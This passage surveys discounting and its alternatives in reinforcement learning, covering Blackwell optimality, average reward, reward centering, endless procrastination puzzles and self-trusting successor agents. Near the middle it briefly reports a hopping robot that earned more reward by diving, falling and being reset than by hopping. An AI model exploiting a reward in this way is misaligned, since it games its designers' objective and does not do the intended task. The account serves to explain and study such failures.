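In the same paper's grid tasks, the best discount factor depended on the layout and the rewards. When the agent had to collect 40 items, the best 1/(1 − γ) was about 16 steps if the items were close together and 32 if they were spread out. In a task with a large, time-limited prize, it was 128. Samiei and colleagues propose learning values under ten discount factors and letting the agent learn how to weight them. Their agent adapted to three tasks in succession, but in the last one it often gave most weight to poorly suited factors and missed some smaller rewards.

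When success earns a single reward of 1 at the end of an episode and every episode lasts H steps, discounting multiplies each policy's probability of success by the same γ^H, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show this in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*. If episodes can end early, discounting favours policies that succeed sooner. At γ = 0.99, certain success at step 100 is worth 0.37, while a 60% chance of success at step 10 is worth 0.54.

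Adalat and colleagues also give a safe setting. If no episode lasts more than H steps, the discounted return understates the probability of success by at most 1 − γ^H. To keep this bias within a tolerance ξ, it is enough to choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

The policy with the highest discounted return then has a probability of success within ξ of the best possible. Long tasks require a γ very close to 1. For example, a tolerance of 5% over 1,000 steps requires a γ of about 0.99995. In tasks that are certain to end, a designer who cares only about success can avoid the problem by setting γ to 1.

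### Shortening a language model's reasoning

Preferring faster success can also be useful. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and computation. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, giving a reward of γ^K for a correct answer after K reasoning tokens and 0 for a wrong one. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting.

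When γ is close to 1, the expected reward is approximately p(1 − (1 − γ)L), where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the reasoning in correct answers. Accuracy therefore matters most, and length mainly decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 (a Blackwell-optimal policy) has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful runs. Putting success first in a shortest-path problem gives the same ordering.

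The discount factor γ may need to be very close to 1 to preserve accuracy. Suppose 400 tokens of reasoning give the right answer 90% of the time and 200 tokens give it 85% of the time. The longer reasoning has a higher expected discounted reward only if γ exceeds about 0.9997. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by experiment, moving it as far below 1 as they could without reducing accuracy in training. They also limited how quickly the model could change, because a model that changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

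Discounting only the reasoning shortened GSM8K responses by 22% for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% for Llama 3 8B, two small open models. On the harder MATH set, it shortened both models' responses by about 22%. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in all four comparisons. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, gave responses 14% to 43% shorter on four other mathematics tests. Their accuracy rose on three of the tests and fell slightly on the fourth. One of the larger gains, Phi-4's rise from 14% to 19% on AIME 2025, amounts to fewer than two problems because that competition has only 30.

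Accuracy was unchanged partly because the researchers kept only values of γ at which training accuracy matched the undiscounted model's. When they varied γ for another small model, lower values reliably shortened its responses but could also make it less accurate. The experiments therefore support using discounting to remove unnecessary reasoning from small models on problems with checkable answers, provided γ is tuned for the model and the task.

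Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty for each token has much the same effect. The two methods differ when the model fails. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so discounting gives the model no direct reason to cut short an attempt that will fail, whereas a penalty per token does.

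## Valuing an endless future without discounting

A designer who has no reason to favour early rewards can drop the discount factor and judge a policy by its reward per step over the long run. Theorists call this the average reward, or the gain:

g = the limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over the first T steps) / T

Like the discounted return, the average reward stays finite in an endless run.

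When states change randomly, the average reward depends on how much time the agent spends in each state. If Sam relaxes every weekend, Sam falls sick after 5% of healthy weekends and recovers after half of the sick ones. In the long run Sam is healthy on 10 weekends in 11 and averages 7 × 10/11, or about 6.36 points. Partying when healthy and relaxing when sick leaves Sam healthy on only 5 weekends in 8, for an average of 6.25. Relaxing when healthy is therefore better, as it was in the undiscounted finite problem when four or more weekends remained.

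### What the average leaves out

In the building example, working forever gives an average reward of 1 per step and building first gives 2, because 100 steps without earnings don't change the average over an endless future. But working for a million steps and then building also gives 2. Average reward therefore ranks building above never building, but ranks all finite delays before building equally.

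The long-run average is hard to use in programs that learn by small adjustments, because a tiny change in a policy can change its average drastically. An agent that starts building with a probability of one in a million at each step will eventually do so, and averages 2. If the probability is exactly zero, the average is 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that such jumps can make gradient-based learning inefficient.

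Policies with the same average reward can differ in bias, which is the expected sum, over the whole run, of each reward minus the policy's average. An agent that builds at once falls 2 short of its average on each of the first 100 steps and then matches it, so its bias is −200. Working for k steps before building adds a shortfall of 1 per step, so the bias becomes −200 − k. Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Revisiting Value Iteration*, call a policy optimal if it has the highest average and, among the policies with that average, the highest bias. By that definition the agent should build at once. Working forever has a bias of 0, but its lower average rules it out.

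Together the two numbers approximate the total reward over a long but finite task, as gT plus the bias. Here the formula is exact once the equipment is finished. It gives 2T − 200 for building and T for working, which are equal at the familiar 200 steps. They also approximate the discounted return when γ is close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the expansion:

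discounted value = g/(1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

At γ = 0.999, the first two terms for building come to 2,000 − 200 = 1,800. The exact value is about 1,810.

Two policies can still have the same average and bias. Suppose one earns 2 immediately, the other earns 2 a step later, and neither earns anything else. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 2. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of finer criteria, introduced by the mathematician Arthur Veinott in 1969, that use later terms of the expansion to break such ties.

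### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell optimality breaks all these ties by requiring a policy to be optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward. Of the two policies that earn 2, only the one that earns it immediately is Blackwell-optimal, since 2 exceeds 2γ for every γ below 1.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, and solving them gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies and states to compare, the ranking of policies in each state stops changing once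 γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal for one γ in that range is therefore optimal for every γ from there up to 1. The argument fails with infinitely many states or actions, where an optimal policy may not exist.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which *every* discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 2^(−1/100), or about 0.9931, in the building example and 30/31, or about 0.968, for Sam.

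The word "every" matters, as one of the paper's examples shows. Action A earns 1 immediately. Action B earns 6 after one step and −8 after two, so it is better than A only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Action C earns 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, so it is worth 1 at γ = 3/4 and less than 1 everywhere else. A is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but a planner that used γ = 3/4 could return C, which is worse than A at any higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. The paper also shows how to construct problems in which the better of two policies changes any even number of times as γ increases, at any chosen discount factors.

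A designer who knew the Blackwell discount factor could set γ slightly above it and use any ordinary discounted method. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound that needs no assumption about how the states connect. Take an MDP with n states, whose probabilities are fractions with denominator m and whose rewards are whole numbers, no larger than q in size, divided by m. Its Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

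η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · q · m^(2n) · 4^n.

The bound holds because two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together. The discount factors at which two policies tie are roots of such a polynomial, and 1 is also a root, so a tie below 1 cannot be arbitrarily close to 1.

For Sam, n = 2, m = 20 and q = 200, which makes η about 1.2 × 10^(−30). Under this bound, Sam would plan with an effective horizon of nearly 10^30 weekends, although any horizon above 31 weekends is enough. For the building example, with 101 states, the bound is a decimal point followed by almost 13,000 nines. Linear programming can in principle solve such problems in polynomial time, because the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but repeated Bellman updates would never finish in practice.

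The true factor can also be inconveniently high. If the equipment took a million steps to build, the factor would be about 0.9999993, and guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error would take about 3.3 million updates. An agent that is still learning its environment cannot calculate the factor. Dewanto and Gallagher found that it was about 0.83 in a small grid task, and that it changed with the number of states and the rewards in ways that were hard to predict.

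A developer also can't just set γ as high as the computer allows, because, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, rounding then hides the bias. In the building example, building at once is worth about 1 unit more than waiting a step, while both values are close to 2/(1 − γ). The single-precision numbers common in neural networks cannot reliably represent a difference of 1 between values above about 16.8 million. Both values pass that level when γ is about 0.9999999. The program would still learn to build but could no longer determine whether to start now or wait.

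Overtaking criteria, which come from growth economics, compare plans without discounting or averaging. One plan overtakes another if its running total is higher at every step after some point. After step 200, building at once stays ahead of working forever, and it eventually stays k units ahead of a plan that works for k steps before building. Some pairs of plans have no winner. If one plan earns 1, 0, 0, 1 in a repeating cycle and the other earns 0, 1, 1, 0, the lead alternates between them forever.

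### Learning relative values from experience

Discounting makes value calculations converge because each update multiplies the error by the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. Without discounting, two guesses that differ by 10 in every state still differ by 10 after any number of updates. An agent can avoid this problem by learning only how much better one state is than another. The bias provides this comparison when it is calculated separately for each starting state, and theorists then call it the relative value, W(s).

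Two equations determine W. The first sets W(s) + g equal to the immediate reward in s plus the average W of the next state. Adding 10 to every W would leave this equation true, so it has more than one solution. The second equation leaves only one by requiring W to average zero when each state is weighted by the share of time the agent spends there.

Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, turn these equations into a learning algorithm for a fixed policy. It uses two independent runs of that policy and a small step size α. At each step:

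1. The program records the state s of run one, the reward r and the next state s′, and adds α(r + W(s′) − W(s)) to its estimate for s.
2. It finds the state ŝ that run two is in and subtracts α(r + W(s)) from the estimate for ŝ, using the old value of W(s).

The addition is the usual bootstrapped update with the discount factor γ set to 1. On its own, it would make the estimates drift upwards forever, because it adds αg to their sum per step on average. The subtraction removes αg plus α times the current average of W, so the drift stops only when W averages zero.

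Suppose Sam always relaxes, every estimate starts at 0, and α is 0.1. In run one Sam is healthy, earns 7 and stays healthy, while in run two Sam is sick. The estimate for health rises to 0.7 and the estimate for sickness falls to −0.7. If α shrinks suitably over time, the estimates settle at about 1.16 for health and −11.57 for sickness. The program must subtract from a state in a separate run because the amount depends on the state in run one, and subtracting it from that same state would make the average result wrong. Running a second copy is easy in a simulator but harder with a single robot, so Tian and colleagues also derive a version that needs only one run.

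The algorithm only evaluates a policy, but the relative values show whether a change would help. Being healthy is worth 12.7 points more than being sick. Partying while healthy earns 3 extra points but lowers the chance of being healthy next weekend by 0.25, an expected loss of about 3.2 points, so Sam should keep relaxing.

Tian and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of a condition number, which measures how strongly the data distinguish the possible estimates. Most earlier analyses of such algorithms had an inverse fourth power. The standard discounted result is also an inverse square, but its condition number includes the factor 1 − γ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the bound by 100. The two settings define the condition number differently, so these results don't show which method needs less data on a given task.

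Mustafin and colleagues prove that, with a known model, repeated Bellman updates converge geometrically even without discounting if the error is measured only in the differences between states' values. They assume that there is only one optimal policy and that it eventually settles into a single set of states.

### Reward centering

As a compromise, reward centering keeps the discount factor but subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. The expansion above shows why this could help. The term g/(1 − γ) is very large when γ is close to 1, and when the average is the same from every state, the term doesn't help the agent compare states. In the building example, raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the value of finished equipment from 2,000 to 20,000. If the program subtracts 2 from each reward, finished equipment is worth 0 at either setting, and a site with nothing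 built yet is worth −190 at the lower setting and −199 at the higher one.

Centering subtracts the same constant from every reward. In a task that never ends, this does not change the ranking of policies, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would still choose not to build.

In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) added centering to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control. After each step, their program moves its estimate of the average reward 0.03% of the way towards the latest reward. It also treats a fall as an ordinary transition to the position after the reset, rather than as the end of an episode.

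Removing the endings exposed a fault in the reward for a one-legged hopping robot. The robot received more reward per step by diving forward, falling and being reset upright than by hopping. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward for staying upright and subtracted 500 from the reward at each fall. With similar changes to three other tasks, the new version performed about as well as ordinary SAC and was less sensitive to γ, particularly near 1, though performance still declined in some tasks at high γ. This comparison kept the timed resets, but Farrahi and Mahmood report that two other studies of reward centering found the same decline without them.

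They then removed the timed resets. In a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for targets, most of ten runs without resets either failed or learned far more slowly. The arm often sat still or stayed pressed against a joint limit, and it visited a much narrower range of positions. The resets had helped the agent explore, and choosing between average and discounted reward would not have replaced that exploration. In simulation, performance recovered after either normalizing the network that estimates values or making the agent act more randomly whenever its average reward stopped rising. On a real robot arm, with a single run per method, only the extra randomness worked.

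### The dispute over discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting is the wrong goal for most continuing tasks, which have no natural episodes. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately. In large problems it can't, because it relies on function approximation, in which a neural network or other compact formula sets the actions for many states together. For example, suppose two corridors look alike to a robot, so it must turn the same way in both, but left is better in one and right is better in the other. Neither policy has the higher value in both corridors, so neither is optimal under this definition.

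The designer can still rank the policies by taking a weighted average of their values across states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting the states in which the agent starts, but object that a long-lived agent may never see those again. The natural alternative is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends in it. If the starting state is drawn with these weights, the expected reward at every step is the average reward g, so the discounted return is g/(1 − γ). Policies therefore rank in the same order as they do by average reward, whatever the discount factor γ is.

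However, ordinary discounted algorithms do not maximize that quantity. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in the present state, so their choice depends on γ. In Naik and colleagues' example, one branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 2 after five steps. With a low γ, the agent takes the smaller reward on every visit. Naik and colleagues accept that γ might serve as a tuning parameter in an algorithm whose stated goal is to maximize average reward.

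Naik and colleagues' argument is convincing when γ is there only to keep the sums finite. It is weaker when the discount factor reflects a real hazard or interest rate, or when the agent's starting states are the ones that matter, as for a robot that leaves the same dock each morning. In those cases a weighted discounted return is a good objective, and Naik and colleagues accept that it could be useful in some applications.

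The average reward gives each policy a single score only if the policy's long-run average is the same from every starting state. If an agent can enter either of two regions and never leave, a policy may do well from one state and badly from another, which again makes policies hard to rank. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking whether every policy settles into a single set of states is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general, even with a complete model.

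Dewanto and Gallagher favor average reward for recurrent MDPs, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. In these MDPs, a policy with the highest average reward is also Blackwell-optimal, and there is no γ to tune. They add that researchers usually report undiscounted totals from tests of fixed length, which are closer to the average reward than to the discounted return the agent was trained on. They also propose treating an episodic task as one endless run that restarts after each episode. That can change the goal. If each restart takes a step, an episode that earns 10 in 10 steps averages 0.91 per step and one that earns 15 in 20 steps averages 0.71, so the agent should choose the episode with the smaller total.

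They also give the case for discounting. Its theory holds however the states connect, its updates always converge when the program stores a separate value for each state, and it makes estimates less noisy, though it distorts them somewhat. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues also support discounting, since planners with little data did better at a lower γ. These are good reasons to use a discount factor in the calculation, but they don't show that the discounted objective matches what the designer wants. The two differ in the case of the agent that never builds.

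### When the two measures agree

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares two ways to value any endless stream of bounded rewards, whether or not they come from an MDP. The first is the limit of the average of the first m rewards as m grows. The second is the limit, as k grows, of the discounted sum of rewards from step k onwards, divided by the total weight of those steps. The discount weights must have a finite sum and never increase, but they need not be geometric. Hutter proves that if both limits exist, they are equal.

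The average reward and the discounted value of the future can each fail to converge over time. If the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the average converges to 1/2. Under geometric discounting, however, the normalized value of the future is 1/(1 + γ) before a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) before a 0, so at γ = 0.9 it alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. The average fails to converge if the runs of 1s and 0s keep doubling in length, because it then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3.

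The theorem concerns two measures of one stream, so it doesn't imply that the same policy maximizes both. An agent that works forever scores 1 on each measure, and an agent that has built its equipment scores 2 on each. With γ = 0.99, the agent still chooses to work.

Hutter instead recommends weighting step k by 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the effective horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Because each step's weight stays the same as time passes, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan later. In the building example, it would work for 240 steps and then build. If the equipment raised earnings by only a tenth, it would start building after about 2,050 steps.

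## How an agent can postpone forever

A finite delay doesn't change average reward, and an agent that ignores delay may never act. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount has a task with no end and can stop once, at any step. Stopping at step k gives a reward of k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 99/100 at step 99, while never stopping gives a reward of 0.

No stopping step is best, because step k + 1 always has a higher payoff than step k. The payoffs approach 1 but never reach it. An agent that always waits for the next, better payoff gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) lists several puzzles of this kind, including the philosopher John Pollock's "EverBetter wine" from 1983. The wine improves as long as the bottle stays shut, so an immortal owner who always waits for it to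 get better never drinks it.

### Two ways of never stopping

Hutter uses an almost identical problem to show why a designer can't simply solve a finite task and then let its length grow. If the task ends at step m, the agent should stop at step m. As m grows, the best step to stop at gets later too, so in the limit the agent never stops.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works k days in a row can then take k² days of holiday, and only the holidays give any reward. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. For any finite lifespan, it is best to do all the work first, so extending this plan to an endless life means working forever. However, an immortal agent that works 1 day and rests 1, works 2 and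 rests 4, works 3 and rests 9, and so on has a long-run average reward of 1 unit a day, which no plan can beat. This differs from the stopping problem, where no plan achieves the limiting value of 1.

An agent can also fail to stop even though it has a best plan at every moment. Consider an agent that counts only the rewards of the present step and the next one. It would get 1/2 for stopping at step 1 and 2/3 for stopping at step 2, so at step 1 it plans to wait once and then stop. At step 2, it also counts the 3/4 it would get for stopping at step 3, so it waits again. It always plans to stop at the next step and never does. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this agent as an example of the worst that changing plans can do. Game programs that search to a fixed depth plan in the same way, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably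 because few games reward waiting like this.

The agent changes its plan because its two-step window moves forward at each step. If it instead counted every reward up to step 10 and none afterwards, at step 1 it would plan to stop at step 10, and it would follow that plan.

Predicting its own later choices also helps the two-step agent. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Suppose the agent's rule is to stop at even-numbered steps. At step 1, it waits because it expects to get 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it stops because it knows that it would wait at step 3, and step 4 is too far away to count. No player gains by breaking this rule. The same is true of a rule of stopping at odd-numbered steps, but that rule yields only 1/2, and the theory doesn't determine which rule the agent should follow.

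Predicting whether it will stop later doesn't help an agent that takes its whole future into account. The agent should wait if it expects to stop later, but stop now if it expects never to stop. So whatever policy it follows, it will have a reason to deviate at some step.

Geometric discounting solves both problems here. Call the present step 0, when stopping pays nothing, and multiply the payoff at step k by γ^k. Waiting from step k to step k + 1 is then worthwhile if

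γ > 1 − 1/(k + 1)².

At γ = 0.98, this is true up to step 6 and false from step 7 onwards, so the agent stops at step 7, for a discounted value of 0.98^7 × 7/8, or about 0.76. When it reaches step 6, its plan is still to stop at step 7. Even a planner that looks only two steps ahead makes the same choices if it discounts rewards.

The best stopping step is roughly the square root of 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.9999 waits about 100 steps. As γ approaches 1, the best stopping step grows without limit, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the problem has infinitely many states, one for each payoff on offer.

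### Whether any choice is rational

Without discounting, there is an argument that the agent has no rational choice at all:

1. The agent must either stop at some step or never stop.
2. For every stopping step, a later one pays more.
3. Every stopping step pays more than never stopping.
4. A choice is rational only if no available alternative is better.

It follows that whatever the agent does is irrational. The first three premises just describe the problem, so anyone who disputes this conclusion has to reject the fourth or change the situation.

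One option is to accept a choice that is close to the best. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using near-optimal policies when the agent has infinitely many actions, since an optimal policy may not exist. In the stopping problem, an agent that tolerates a loss of up to 0.01 can stop at step 99 or later. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and a smaller one always allows a higher payoff, but this seems acceptable in practice because the agent can't lose more than the tolerance. The agent must apply the tolerance to its whole plan, however. Waiting one more step never reduces what it could still get, so if it checked each action separately, waiting would always be within the tolerance.

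A more direct reply is to deny that choosing an option is always irrational when a better one exists. If there is no best option, an agent can't be faulted for not choosing it, just as no one can be faulted for not naming the largest whole number. I find no good answer to that point in the argument's own terms, but denying the premise doesn't explain what is wrong with never stopping.

A weaker rule, that the agent should never choose an option worse than every alternative, does rule out never stopping. But it allows the agent to stop at step 1 for half of what it could have had, so the agent still needs a tolerance.

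The agent could also commit in advance to a particular step, say step 1,000. Commitment doesn't tell it which step to choose, but it prevents a fresh decision at every step. Arntzenius and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven later if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he gains on balance and accepts. Each evening God repeats the offer and the man accepts again, so he spends eternity in Hell.

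Arntzenius and colleagues argue that standard decision theory is right about each of the man's choices, and that he does badly because he can't bind himself to stop. They reject the idea that each choice was rational but the pattern was not. A rule about patterns would have no force, they argue, because people only ever face particular decisions at particular times.

In their puzzle of Satan's Apple, the case for each choice is even stronger. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. Suppose the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −1,000. Whichever piece Eve considers, she does better by taking it. If she takes finitely many of the others, adding this one keeps the number finite, and if she takes infinitely many of the others,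 God expels her anyway. But taking every piece gives her 1 − 1,000 = −999, while taking only the first ten gives her about 0.999.

In the stopping problem, waiting is better than stopping only if the agent will stop later. But Eve has reason to take a piece regardless of what she does with the others, so even a perfect forecast of her own behaviour wouldn't help her.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, by Bartha, Barker and Hájek, describes the general pattern as a series of apparently reasonable choices that converges on a result much worse than the results leading up to it. The paper points out that an agent who chooses this way is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but lose money overall, although the agent's preferences have no obvious fault. In the stopping problem, a trader could offer to move the agent's stopping step from k to k + 1 for a fee of half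 what the move gains. Starting from step 1, the fees add up to 1/4. After infinitely many trades the agent has no stopping step left, and it would pay another 1/4 to get step 1 back.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that philosophers should not excuse a decision rule on the grounds that it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. He argues that this excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

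The dispute matters less for an artificial agent, because its designer can supply the commitment by programming a deadline, and can also choose a goal for which a best plan exists. Arntzenius and colleagues call excluding infinite options or unbounded utilities from decision theory a "craven line of retreat". That is a reasonable objection to a general theory of rationality that excludes them, but it doesn't give a designer a reason to choose an unbounded goal.

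### Trusting a successor to act

An agent can postpone a task forever, even when waiting gains nothing, if it trusts its successors in the wrong way. Suppose that pressing a button once, at any time, gives a reward of 1. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, which may be the same program one step later or an improved version. Because an agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, it has to reason about the successor abstractly, as Fallenstein and Soares explain. One way to do this is to act only on proofs and assume that whatever the successor proves is true.

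The agent at step 1 can then reason that its successor will act only after proving that someone will press the button, and that whatever the successor proves is true. The agent concludes that someone will press the button even if it doesn't, so it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button.

Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of theories that all include ordinary arithmetic. Each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. According to the theorem, such theories have only "nonstandard" models, which are number systems with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (1, 2, 3 and so on). For the button, this would mean that someone presses it at one of the extra steps,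 which no agent ever reaches.

An agent that withholds this trust has the opposite problem. A consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own soundness, so an agent that relies on such a system can't generally approve a successor that uses the same one. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn that an agent's method of reasoning about successors can be too powerful or too weak. Their abstract, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), calls the second failure the Löbian obstacle, where the agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. They offer only partial solutions.

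The difficulty disappears when the line of successors has a known end. If there will be only 1,000, the designer can give each one a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor's, and the last has no successor to leave the button to. A chance that handovers fail also helps, provided the agent can weigh probabilities. If each handover has a 2% chance of failing, the agent should press the button at once. In the stopping problem, the same 2% chance acts as a discount factor of 0.98, so the agent stops at step 7.

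Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties "tile", meaning that an agent with them has no motive to change them over time. Tiling alone doesn't ensure that the button gets pressed, because each agent in the paradox believes that its successor's rule will work and so has no motive to change the rule that causes the failure.

### When a best plan exists

Discounting works in the stopping problem because the payoffs never exceed 1. It can fail when rewards grow without limit. Suppose that the agent in the building example can build repeatedly, and that each round takes 100 steps, earns nothing and doubles its earnings per step. If it does all its building before it starts work, n rounds give a discounted return of

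(2γ^100)^n / (1 − γ).

Each extra round of building multiplies the return by 2γ^100, which is about 1.21 at γ = 0.995. Working immediately returns 200, building for one round first returns about 242, and building for ten rounds returns about 1,363. Because the returns have no upper limit, no plan is best or even within a fixed distance of the best. An agent that always chooses another round never starts working, so it gets no return.

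When γ is below about 0.9931, the threshold for building once, each round of building lowers the return and the agent never builds. Above that threshold, another round is always better, so adjusting γ doesn't make the agent build a moderate amount.

The agent might also work between rounds. At γ = 0.995, the discounted return is infinite whether the agent works for one step or 38 steps after each round, so it can't be used to rank these plans, which is the problem discounting was supposed to solve.

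A cap on earnings restores a best plan. If the equipment can't earn more than 1,024 units a step, the agent should build ten rounds and then work. Slower growth can have the same effect. Suppose each round added 1 unit a step instead of doubling earnings. At γ = 0.995, a second round would raise earnings from 2 to 3, which isn't enough to make up for the delay, so the agent should build only once. Earnings could still grow without limit, but the discount weights would eventually shrink faster than earnings grew.

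Lattimore and Hutter give general conditions under which an optimal policy exists:

- The agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1. (Other fixed limits work too, since the designer can rescale the rewards.)
- The expected weighted reward still to come after step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

With bounded rewards, any discount weights that have a finite sum satisfy the third condition.

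The proof uses the fact that a series of policies can't get better forever without approaching some limiting policy. In a task without chance, if the values of an infinite series of policies approach the highest possible value, infinitely many of those policies must share the same first action, because there are only finitely many actions. Infinitely many of those must share the same second action, and so on. These shared actions make up the limiting policy. If rewards after step t hardly count when t is large, the limiting policy is worth almost as much as the policies that match it up to step t, so it reaches the highest possible value.

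The same construction, applied to the undiscounted stopping problem, gives the policy of never stopping, because every plan to stop after step t begins with t waits. That policy is worth 0, although the plans' values approach 1. The problem violates the third condition only if the condition must hold for all policies at once. Lattimore and Hutter state it for each policy separately, which is too weak. Each plan to stop at some step k meets their version because it yields no reward after k, yet at every step some plan still has almost 1 in reward to come.

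### Discounting without changes of plan

An agent that has a best plan may still abandon it. Lattimore and Hutter identify exactly which forms of discounting prevent this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every step t from k onwards.

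Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how plans compare, so an agent whose weights change only in this way keeps to its plan. If the relative weight of two steps changes, the agent will change its choice between some pair of rewards at those steps.

If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent method, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Two successive steps both get nearer as time passes, and their relative weight must stay the same for the agent to be time-consistent, so each step of delay has to multiply the weight by the same factor. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent loses little if the weights change only slightly over time, so rounding errors or a sufficiently distant cut-off are not a serious problem.

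Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe human choices, gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn). With κ = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, while the tenth reduces it by only an eleventh. If each step is a day, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and the $110 is still a day away, which makes it worth $55, so the agent takes the $100.

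Such changes can also make an agent postpone forever. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017), an agent can take a reward of 4 at any step or spend six steps on a job that gives a reward of 1,000 at the end. At κ = 10, starting the job at once is worth about 19.7 over the next seven steps, and taking the 4 first is worth about 20.4, so the agent takes the 4. It faces the same comparison at the next step and never starts the job.

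Lamont and colleagues observed this behaviour in a simulation. At each of 200 steps, the agent planned to start the job at the next step. It collected 792 units, while an agent that always did the job collected 33,000. The reported κ was 1.8, although by the paper's formula the behaviour should occur only when κ is above about 8. The simulation therefore illustrates the behaviour but doesn't reliably show when it occurs.

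A designer can avoid such changes by attaching the weights to dates instead of delays. Hutter's weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) do this, as do weights of 1/k², so both satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition with α(k) = 1. Hutter's weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half as much. An agent at step k therefore gives half of its remaining weight to the next k steps, so its horizon grows with its age. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

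If this agent faces the stopping problem at step 100 of its life, it stops 7 steps later, like the agent with γ = 0.98. If it faces the problem at step 10,000, it waits 70 steps. In both cases it follows its original plan. However, two agents with the same goal and information will act differently if their ages differ, and resetting an agent's clock makes it short-sighted again.

Lamont and colleagues also tested weights of 1/k^1.01. Their agent never changed its plan, and it moved from the small reward to the job as it aged. But under the formula it should have preferred the job from the start, so the approximate search method probably caused the delay.

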